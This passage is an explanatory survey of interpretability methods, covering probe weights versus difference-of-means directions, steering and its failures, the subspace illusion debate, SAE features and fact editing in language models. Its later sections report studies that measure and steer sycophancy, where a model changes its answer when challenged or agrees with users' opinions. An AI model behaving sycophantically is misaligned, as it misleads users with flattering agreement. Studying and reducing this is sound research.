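The experiment tested training penalties, not edits, but the same algebra applies. A linear classifier r ignores the background on average only if r·Δ = 0. Forcing r·w to zero instead still lets the classifier use the background.

Ridge probes also lie between the two directions. With a penalty of strength λ, their weights are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, which in the two-number example works out as follows:

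| Penalty λ | Direction of the probe's weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) |
| 36 | (1, −0.1) |

A heavy penalty therefore brings the filter close to the pattern. This may be why ridge probes for birth years changed Llama-2's answers when ordinary probes couldn't. Dropout has a similar effect on a least-squares probe, because randomly blanking entries is equivalent to penalizing each squared weight in proportion to its entry's variance. Blanking half of the entries in this example also gives (1, −0.5). Tucker and colleagues introduced dropout to deal with duplicate information, but it may have helped partly by moving their probes toward the difference of means. However, many of their probes had hidden layers, and this calculation doesn't apply to those probes.

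### How far apart the directions are in practice

Two recent studies measured these angles in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models work through questions step by step and saved the representation at each word of the reasoning. They then inserted each representation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They used 150 probes to predict this outcome from the representation, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models.

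They calculated each probe's pattern by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix. The median cosine between that pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, so the theory for least-squares probes holds closely for these logistic probes. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's own weights was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. These cosines are still much higher than chance, since two random directions in a space this large usually have a cosine of only 0.01 or 0.02.

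The weights also depended more on which questions the probe had seen. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for the patterns and for the differences of means. This suggests that the weights partly reflect noise in a particular sample. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their edits from average representations. They didn't try steering along the weights, so the study doesn't show how the angles it measures affect steering.

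In the other study, *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions. The system prompt, which a developer writes, might ask for an answer in JSON while the user asks for plain English. The researchers tried three ways to predict, from the last position in the prompt, which instruction the model would follow: the difference of means, the filter Σ⁻¹Δ, and a logistic probe. The table shows the average absolute cosine between each pair of resulting directions.

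| Directions compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means and Σ⁻¹Δ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means and logistic probe | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Σ⁻¹Δ and logistic probe | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Here the difference of means was almost perpendicular to both kinds of filter, and it was the worst at reading. In Llama, its accuracy peaked at 81 percent, compared with 92 for the logistic probe and 97 for Σ⁻¹Δ. A classifier got 80 percent without the representation, using only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompt presented them. Someone choosing a direction by its accuracy would have dismissed the difference of means as nearly useless.

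The logistic probe and Σ⁻¹Δ also differ a lot from each other, although both are filters. A space with thousands of dimensions has many low-variance directions that a classifier can use to cancel noise, and small differences in the training method can change which ones it uses.

### Which direction steers better

In most direct comparisons, including the one Li and colleagues made for inference-time intervention, the difference of means is a better writing direction than probe weights. They used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene and the difference of means as the direction.

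Marks and Tegmark found something similar in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) when they studied how LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. Classifiers based on the difference of means generalised to new kinds of statement about as well as other probes, but editing along that direction had more influence on whether the model treated a statement as true than editing along the other probes' directions. Their explanation resembles the two-number example. If the direction for truth isn't perpendicular to the direction for some unrelated feature, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from truth until the unrelated feature no longer affects the classifier's output.

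AxBench found the same order, but both methods scored so low that the choice between them explains only a small part of the problem. TalkTuner's result has a different explanation, because its reading and control probes were both weight vectors.

In the clearest example of a good reading direction that works poorly for writing, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward the system prompt's instruction in four of their conflicts. Without steering, the model followed that instruction in 13.2 percent of the usable answers. Steering along Σ⁻¹Δ, the direction that best separated the two outcomes, raised this to only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Surprisingly, steering along the average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0 percent, although such probes are also trained to separate outcomes.

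That average is still made of filters, so a filter can sometimes write well. None of the four probes did so alone. At a strength where the average reached 39.5 percent, they reached 11 to 26 percent. Each probe may have learned to cancel noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging would weaken those parts and keep what the probes had in common. The researchers didn't steer along the difference of means, so we don't know whether it would have done better than the average.

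The 53 percent figure also combines very different results. Each conflict had two versions, with the instructions swapped between the system prompt and the user. Six of the eight versions ended up above 65 percent, and the other two didn't improve. The automatic checker counted some failures as successes. When the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past, it counted a strongly steered answer in the future tense as present.

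Comparisons like these also depend on how researchers set the strength of each edit. Moving along a probe's weight vector raises its score more than moving the same distance in any other direction. So if researchers scale two edits to change the score equally, the edit along the weight vector will be shorter, which puts it at a disadvantage if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. Giving both edits the same length removes that disadvantage but ignores how far z normally moves in each direction. Tuning the strength separately for each method, as AxBench does, is fairer.

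### Starting from the model's output

The filter and the pattern both come from how representations vary across inputs. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch start instead with how a language model uses z at its last layer, where it scores every word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of z with that word's output vector.

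Park and colleagues define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Subtracting the output vector of "king" from that of "queen" gives a measurement direction g, and g·z measures how much more likely the model makes "queen" than "king". To write gender, they want an intervention direction that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated concepts, such as whether the next word is English or French.

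These can be different directions, as a simplified vocabulary of four words shows:

| Word | Output vector | Score change after adding (1, 0) to z | Score change after adding (1, −1) to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi (French for "king") | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine (French for "queen") | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The measurement direction for gender is (1, 0). Adding it to z raises "queen" and "roi" equally relative to "king", so the edit also pushes the model toward French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises both words for a queen equally and leaves both words for a king unchanged.

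The problem is that gender and language aren't perpendicular here. Their measurement directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with what they call a causal inner product, which is chosen so that unrelated concepts are perpendicular. They calculate it as

⟨g, h⟩ = gᵀC⁻¹h

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The intervention direction is then C⁻¹g. For the four words above, this gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1) as it should.

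In the earlier example, (1, −1) was the reading direction and (1, 0) the writing direction, but here they are swapped. The two accounts are consistent because they concern different questions and use different covariances. Haufe and colleagues ask how z changes when the concept changes in the input, and they use Σ, the covariance of representations across inputs. Park and colleagues ask which change to z would alter one concept in the output, and they use C, the covariance of output vectors across words.

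Their account applies more directly to steering because it includes how the model uses z. However, it is exact only at the last layer, because an edit in the middle of the model passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the output vectors. The formula for C also assumes that unrelated concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, which can only be roughly true of real words.

### When the difference of means fails too

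The difference of means is often the better of the two simple directions, but it can be unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, they calculated the difference of means between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't, then added it while the model answered new questions.

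On average, steering made the model more likely to choose the answer that showed the behaviour, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 percent for one behaviour to 50 percent for another.

Poor estimates of the direction don't seem to be the main cause. Braun (2025) reports in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that about 150 pairs of answers were enough to find a stable direction for most behaviours, and the experiments used 250. Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem either. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt for producing the example representations, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type of prompt was clearly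 best. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Two measurements did predict which behaviours were steerable. One was how much the two groups of representations overlapped along the difference of means. The groups were completely separate for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and overlapped heavily for the hardest. The other was how closely each question's change from one answer to the other lined up with the average change.

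Overlap alone is not necessarily a problem. In the two-number example, noise makes the groups overlap along (1, 0), yet adding (2, 0) changes the concept in exactly the right way. If the two answers to a question had the same noise, subtracting one representation from the other would remove it, and every individual change would be exactly (2, 0). For the behaviours that were hard to steer, however, the individual changes pointed in many directions.

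Those behaviours may not have a single pattern. Suppose the behaviour changes z by (1, 3) for half of the questions and by (1, −3) for the other half. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is about 72 degrees away from the change that any question needs. Similarly, Fel and colleagues point out that a linear probe may read a concept that a model represents along a curve, even though changing the concept properly requires a nonlinear edit.

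In his thesis, Braun also tested whether other directions separate the groups better. For the behaviours that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped along the difference of means but not along the weights of a classifier trained with either logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis (a version of Σ⁻¹Δ). Taken at face value, this means the two kinds of answer are clearly separated in the model's representations, but not along the direction used to steer it.

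Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 representations he had used to fit the classifiers, and each representation has 4,096 entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The result would mean much more if the groups stayed separate on new questions. Braun also didn't steer along the classifiers' directions, so the thesis doesn't show whether they would have worked where the difference of means failed.

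Choosing better examples can still help for some behaviours. Fel and colleagues looked for a sycophancy direction, measuring sycophancy by how often a model changed its answer after a user challenged it. They compared three directions, each a difference of means computed from different examples. The most effective came from pairs of replies that gave an answer and also agreed or disagreed with the user in words ("You're right, I apologize for the mistake"). Depending on the strength and sign of the edit, this direction moved the share of changed answers anywhere from 90 percent to zero, while a random direction lowered it only to 43 percent. Replies that contained only the letter of the answer gave a less effective direction.

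The examples also determine what else the edit changes. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, even if it is unrelated to the concept. This may partly explain why editing the gender in biographies also changed the jobs they described. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the same 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds, so that only the background differed. Such pairs are much harder to make for a concept like honesty.

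## What a successful or failed edit shows

Suppose a researcher writes a nearby car into the driving agent's representation z, and the agent stops. The usual conclusion is that the agent uses its representation of nearby cars. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe can read the property from z, so z encodes it.
2. The edit changes the probe's output, so it has changed the property in z.
3. The model then behaves as it would if the property really had been different.
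4. Therefore the model uses the property when nobody is editing it.

A model can encode a property without using it, which is already a problem for any argument that stops at step 1. Step 2 assumes that the edit changed the property and nothing else that matters. Step 4 is the least secure, because an edited model may reach the predicted output through a computation that the unedited model never performs.

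How strongly a successful edit suggests that a model uses a property depends on how often such edits succeed in models that don't use it. Suppose an edit produces the predicted behaviour 80 percent of the time when a model uses the property and 20 percent when it doesn't. A success is then four times as likely if the model uses the property. But if the researcher searched for a direction that produces the behaviour, the 20 percent might rise to 70, and a success would be almost no evidence that the model uses the property. A failure is also weak evidence if edits usually miss the copy of the information that the model relies on, because they will then fail about as often whether or not the model uses the property.

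### Measuring what else an edit changed

Completeness and selectivity, which Canby and colleagues used to compare edits in BERT, are attempts to test step 2. Both depend on validation probes, trained separately from the probes that made the edit. Let δ be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, δ is just the change in the probability of one of them. Then

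completeness = 1 − δ(probe's output after the edit, target output)

selectivity = 1 − δ(output for another property after the edit, output before it) / m

where m is the largest change that was possible from the starting point.

Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural in "the boy with the keys". If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.9. Suppose a second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.70. This drop of 0.25 makes selectivity 1 − 0.25/0.95, or about 0.74. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, about 0.81. An edit that removes the property should instead make every value equally probable, and the completeness formula then includes an extra factor to keep the worst score at zero.

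The validation probes would be misleading if the two nouns in most of their training sentences were both singular or both plural, because a probe for the number of "boy" could then rely partly on the number of "keys". Canby and colleagues prevented this by choosing sentences so that the two nouns' numbers were independent. They found that more reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, as one would expect if the edits work through grammatical number.

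Selectivity covers only the properties tested, and here there was just one. An edit could leave "keys" alone and still change the sentence's tense or formality. Completeness is also limited, because an edit can be complete for one copy of the information while the model's later layers use another.

A high score also doesn't show that a model uses a property if the search for the edit targeted the model's output. Khorasani and colleagues' method reached perfect completeness in their tests and usually had the highest reliability, but it follows the gradient of the model's answer, so a change in that answer is not evidence that the model uses the edited property.

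### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can succeed through a path the model doesn't normally use. The paper studies interchange interventions, which replace part of one input's representation with the same part of another's.

The paper's simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, the output is just h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ is "disconnected" because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while h₂ is "dormant" because it could affect the output but never varies.

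We now run the network on 1 and replace the hidden vector's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from a run on 5. The two hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of that difference along v is (2, 2, 0), so the edited vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network would give the same output for an input of 5, even though v has no h₃ component. The edit picks up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

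An edit can push z outside its normal range and still act on the right variable. No input produces (3, 2, 1), but the same is true of (1, 0, 5), the result of swapping h₃, the value that really carries x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, when it had to finish a sentence with the right name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use that record to copy the other name.

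The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name, once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once among the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space are disconnected from its output.

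The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
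| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that key later heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping the entire MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on dimensions that cannot influence the output by themselves. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' choice of name is most sensitive.

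### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

They first show that the test for illusions can reject a good direction. In the three-number network, any direction perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) is disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to be an illusion too.

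This result depends on how one scales the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and this vector is shorter.

| Direction | Output with the whole direction | After removing the disconnected part | After also rescaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃, which carries x | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Disconnected plus dormant | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

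Both directions pass with rescaling and fail without it, so the test can't distinguish them in this network, where the connected part of any direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). An MLP with 768 outputs allows many more possibilities, so the test can be informative in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, and they consider this a failure to find anything relevant. A large percentage reduction in preference can mean little. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an edit lowers it to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half while the model's behaviour stays the same. In GPT-2, however, the right name is typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one before the edit, and a 46.7 percent reduction in preference lowers that to about six times. This is a large effect for one component, although it rarely changes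 the answer. Makelov and colleagues note that three such components would change the answer reliably.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that this training produces a direction that only returns one answer and would probably fail on any other fact. Their objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

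Another possible explanation of the MLP result is that the layer contains two real signals about name position that normally cancel out, and the edit changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but consider it unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of the model should contain such a direction, and that it would be strange if all of those layers had a hidden role.

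Both papers support the same conclusion about where GPT-2 keeps this information, although the two groups argue over the word. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, swaps in the residual stream gave the predicted answer 70 percent of the time, and swaps in the MLP did so 4 percent of the time.

### Comparing a direction with the whole representation

Swapping the whole MLP exposed the problem, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes this simple check as a reference for every learned direction. Copying a whole representation from one run to another involves no training, so the result shows what the network itself does with that representation.

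For small changes, the effects of separate parts add up. Let d be the difference between the two representations and g the gradient of the output. The effect of copying everything is about g·d. If d is the sum of two perpendicular parts, d₁ and d₂, then

g·d = g·d₁ + g·d₂

If copying d₁ has a larger effect than copying everything, copying d₂ must move the output the other way. In GPT-2's MLP, copying the direction reduced the preference by 46.7 percent, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8 percent, so copying the rest of the layer must increase it by about 55 percent. This figure is rough because the later layers are nonlinear.

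Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole representation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that editing along a direction learned at the last point before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did.

They trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS normally minimizes a loss that keeps falling as the edit's effect grows. When they changed only the objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models at the last point before the output. With the usual objective, DAS also found effects at places inside the network where copying the whole representation had no significant effect.

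Even Makelov and colleagues' good direction had too large an effect. Editing along it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for editing the whole residual stream. They had trained the direction to change the preference as much as possible, so although it may well be the right one, the size of its effect probably exaggerates its role in GPT-2. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to steer the model.

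### Why some researchers ask for a removal test

A large enough push along almost any direction connected to a model's output can change that output. Suppose the driving agent stops when its score, z₁ + 0.1z₂, is high enough. The value z₂ is 1 when a car is near and −1 otherwise, while z₁ depends on brake lights and ranges from −5 to 5. A probe can detect nearby cars perfectly from z₂, and adding 50 to z₂ raises the score by 5, which may well stop the agent. The direction therefore passes both detection and steering tests. But setting z₂ to zero changes the score by only 0.1, so the agent hardly relies on it.

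Some researchers therefore want a third test, in which they delete the direction and check whether the behaviour weakens, as in amnesic probing. Deletion shows whether the behaviour depends on the direction, while steering shows whether a change along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour.

The two tests can identify different parts of a model even for a single prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studied a language model with GPT-2 Small's design, counting each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as one component. In a typical prediction, removing thirteen particular components changed the answer, while removing thirteen random ones did not. But eight components were enough to produce the same word when every other component at that position was set to zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions.

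Like other kinds of erasure, removal can delete correlated information that the model depends on, and later layers can restore what it deleted. A researcher can be most confident when removal weakens the behaviour, steering restores or strengthens it, and random edits of the same size do neither.

### Why an edit can fail

A failed edit is weak evidence that a model ignores a property, because the edit can fail for many other reasons. The model may hold redundant copies of the information, as in Tucker and colleagues' agents. The edited direction may decode the property well without matching how the model's activations change with it. The researcher may have edited the wrong layer.

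Oskin measured how much of a written direction survives to the end of the model. Writing before the second layer preserved about a tenth of it, while writing in the last third preserved up to eight tenths. Writing at the last layer preserved less, because that layer uses up this kind of information instead of passing it on. An edit in the first layers could therefore fail just because little of it survives to the layers where it would have an effect.

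A direction can also persist through later layers without having any effect, because no later component responds to it. Oskin found that the residual stream can carry even a randomly chosen direction that nothing in the trained model is set up to read. To make use of such directions, Oskin added an attention head that marked a chosen word and a neuron two layers later that responded to the mark. With both in place, an edit took effect only in texts where the chosen word had appeared earlier. A researcher who wrote such a direction without adding the neuron would have little reason to expect any change in behaviour, even if a probe could read the direction accurately.

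For a failed edit to be informative, a researcher would need to show that the same kind of edit, at the same layer and strength, does change another behaviour that depends on that layer. The researcher should also use validation probes to check that the failed edit changed the property. If both checks pass, it becomes more plausible that the model doesn't use the property at that layer.

### Features that respond and features that produce

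Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features give some of the clearest examples of the difference between detecting a concept and making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model write about it.

They first apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder vector to get the 20 words the feature would promote most. The input score is the share of these words among the words that most strongly activate the feature. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," raise the feature a lot, and measure how much more likely the top word on the list becomes.

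| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Effect of raising it | At high strength, the model repeats "school" | At a suitable strength, the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl's hair |

The "primary" feature responds to the word "primary", and raising it makes the model continue as if it had just read that word. The researchers scored 100 random features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third mostly showed the reverse pattern, and those in between had low scores on both.

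Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the model wrote words from the list, from 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. That test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether those words become more likely. The AxBench results are better evidence because a language model judges the answers.

| Gemma-2-9B on AxBench (0 to 2) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
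|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is about right relative to AxBench's figures. But their unfiltered scores were already much higher than AxBench's, so filtering itself improved them only by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Each AxBench concept comes from one feature's label, so dropping a feature seems to drop its concept too, and the filtered average then covers fewer and probably easier concepts than the other methods' scores. The output score predicts with little compute which features will steer well, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has only an input feature.

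Choosing features by other statistics has similar problems. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steering with more of the top-ranked features didn't steadily improve results under any of the ranking methods. Replacing the lower half of the chosen features with random ones of similar or somewhat lower rank sometimes improved results.

### Separate dimensions for reading and writing

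Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report a similar split among the entries of z. They detect a concept without training a probe, by finding the entries whose signs are most consistent across words related to it. In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this method separated a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly, with AUROC scores of at least 0.995.

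Flipping those signs while the model was running lowered the scores of the concept's words by 5 to 22 points on average. Flipping random entries had no effect, and neither did forcing the signs toward the concept. Editing the entries could therefore suppress a concept but not introduce it.

To introduce a concept, the researchers used a different pattern, taken from the output vectors of the concept's words. With it, the models wrote fluently about the chosen concept 60 to 77 percent of the time. For example, Gemma continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a supermarket visit when the concept was food and a doctor's visit when it was the body. How much an entry mattered for reading was almost unrelated to how much it mattered for writing, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11.

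Editing the reading entries may have failed to introduce a concept partly because of a ceiling effect. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that those entries already had the expected signs, so forcing them changed little. The near-zero correlation also doesn't describe the edit exactly, because the researchers added the writing pattern just before a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, which transformed it before it entered the residual stream. The entries most useful for detection were clearly not the ones that determine the output words, but it is less clear that the model keeps the two roles in separate places.

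### Two kinds of agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) examines why a model agrees with its user. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct an opinion, such as that cats are better than dogs, and told it the opposite in separate conversations. On some topics the model agreed with both opinions, which is good evidence of sycophancy. On others, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed only with the true statement.

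The steering direction was the difference of means between cases of disagreement and agreement. Steering with it reduced sycophantic agreement by 89 percent, but also reduced agreement with well-established facts by 14 percent. Both rates started above 90 percent, so steering affected sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement, though not exclusively.

Before the reply began, the model's representations of the two kinds of agreement varied along different directions, which overlapped much less than those from random divisions of the same data. But the steering direction was about equally close to both groups. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that the edit can't use this difference.

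This is weaker evidence for an unwritable property than it may appear. Buchan's direction pooled sycophantic and factual agreement, so nothing in its construction would make it target only one of them. A more direct attempt would use the difference between the two, which the study didn't report trying. The two kinds of agreement also involved different topics, mostly matters of taste for one and science and history for the other, so their representations may differ because of the subject rather than the reason for agreeing.

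Buchan limits the claim to one method and, mainly, one model. A second model, Mistral-7B, couldn't be used for the comparison because steering had too little effect on it. The study's most practical result is that testing only false statements is risky. The model rarely agreed with false statements even before steering, so such a test would not have shown its loss of agreement with true ones.

### Predicting a right answer without being able to cause one

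Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried harder to edit a property that could be read from a model's internal representations. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each word-piece. A probe used the first 48 word-pieces of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before any answer appeared, to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the words it was writing.

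Some of this signal may reflect how hard the question is. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. But difficulty can't explain why the probe scored right answers above wrong answers to the same question 74 percent of the time.

Kirin then tried to make the model succeed more often by adding a direction to its representations. The seven ways of choosing the direction were:

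- the probe's weight vector
- the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction
- the gradient of a probe's score
- a small trained network based on a classifier
- a small network trained to make the correct answer more likely
- a small network trained by reinforcement learning to earn a reward for success

None of the edits consistently raised success on new questions. The edits did change the output text, and stronger edits changed it more, so a lack of effect on the output doesn't explain the failure. The network trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. Kirin acknowledges that the tests were small enough to miss modest gains.

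There may be no direction that works here, because whether an answer will be right depends on many steps the model hasn't yet taken. The probe may be detecting early signs of a right answer, such as a correct first inference, and strengthening those signs won't supply the later steps. Changing "boy" to "boys" is much easier, because the later layers need only that one fact to produce the right verb. The probe was still useful without steering. When the model could decline to answer 30 percent of the puzzles, using a version of the probe that read the reasoning up to the final answer to pick them gave 92.6 percent accuracy on the rest, compared with 88.4 percent using simple measures such as length and confidence.

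### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often assumed that the best place to edit a fact in a language model is where the model stores it. A popular way to find that place is causal tracing. Researchers scramble the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", restore the original representation at one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back. The ROME method then changes the weights of an MLP in the chosen layer so that the model says "Rome" instead.

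Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing doesn't predict which layers are best for editing a fact. Edits can succeed in layers where, according to tracing, the model doesn't store the fact. Many earlier studies had tested their claims about where a model stores something by editing that place and checking that the behaviour changed. The paper points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one to edit, or that edits work better where tracing gives a stronger result.

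Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the subspace illusion. ROME adds a simple term to the MLP's output matrix W:

W' = W + abᵀ

For hidden values x, this adds (b·x)a to the layer's output. The vector b determines which subjects trigger the change, and a pushes the model toward the new answer. Editing x along a single direction v can produce nearly the same result without changing any weights. One part of v must produce a when multiplied by W. The other, disconnected part has no effect on the output by itself, so it can respond to the subject, as h₁ responded to the input in the three-number network.

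In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an edit of this kind closely matched ROME. Removing the disconnected part of v lowered every success score below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer. A weight edit can therefore create its own path from the subject to the new answer in many layers, whether or not the model stored the original fact there.

Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME, since an edit to a fact is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in that layer. They measured only whether the model gave the new answer, so these scores don't show whether its answers to related questions, such as which river flows past the tower, would be consistent with the new one. A developer choosing where to edit would do better to try several layers and test related facts than to rely on causal tracing alone.
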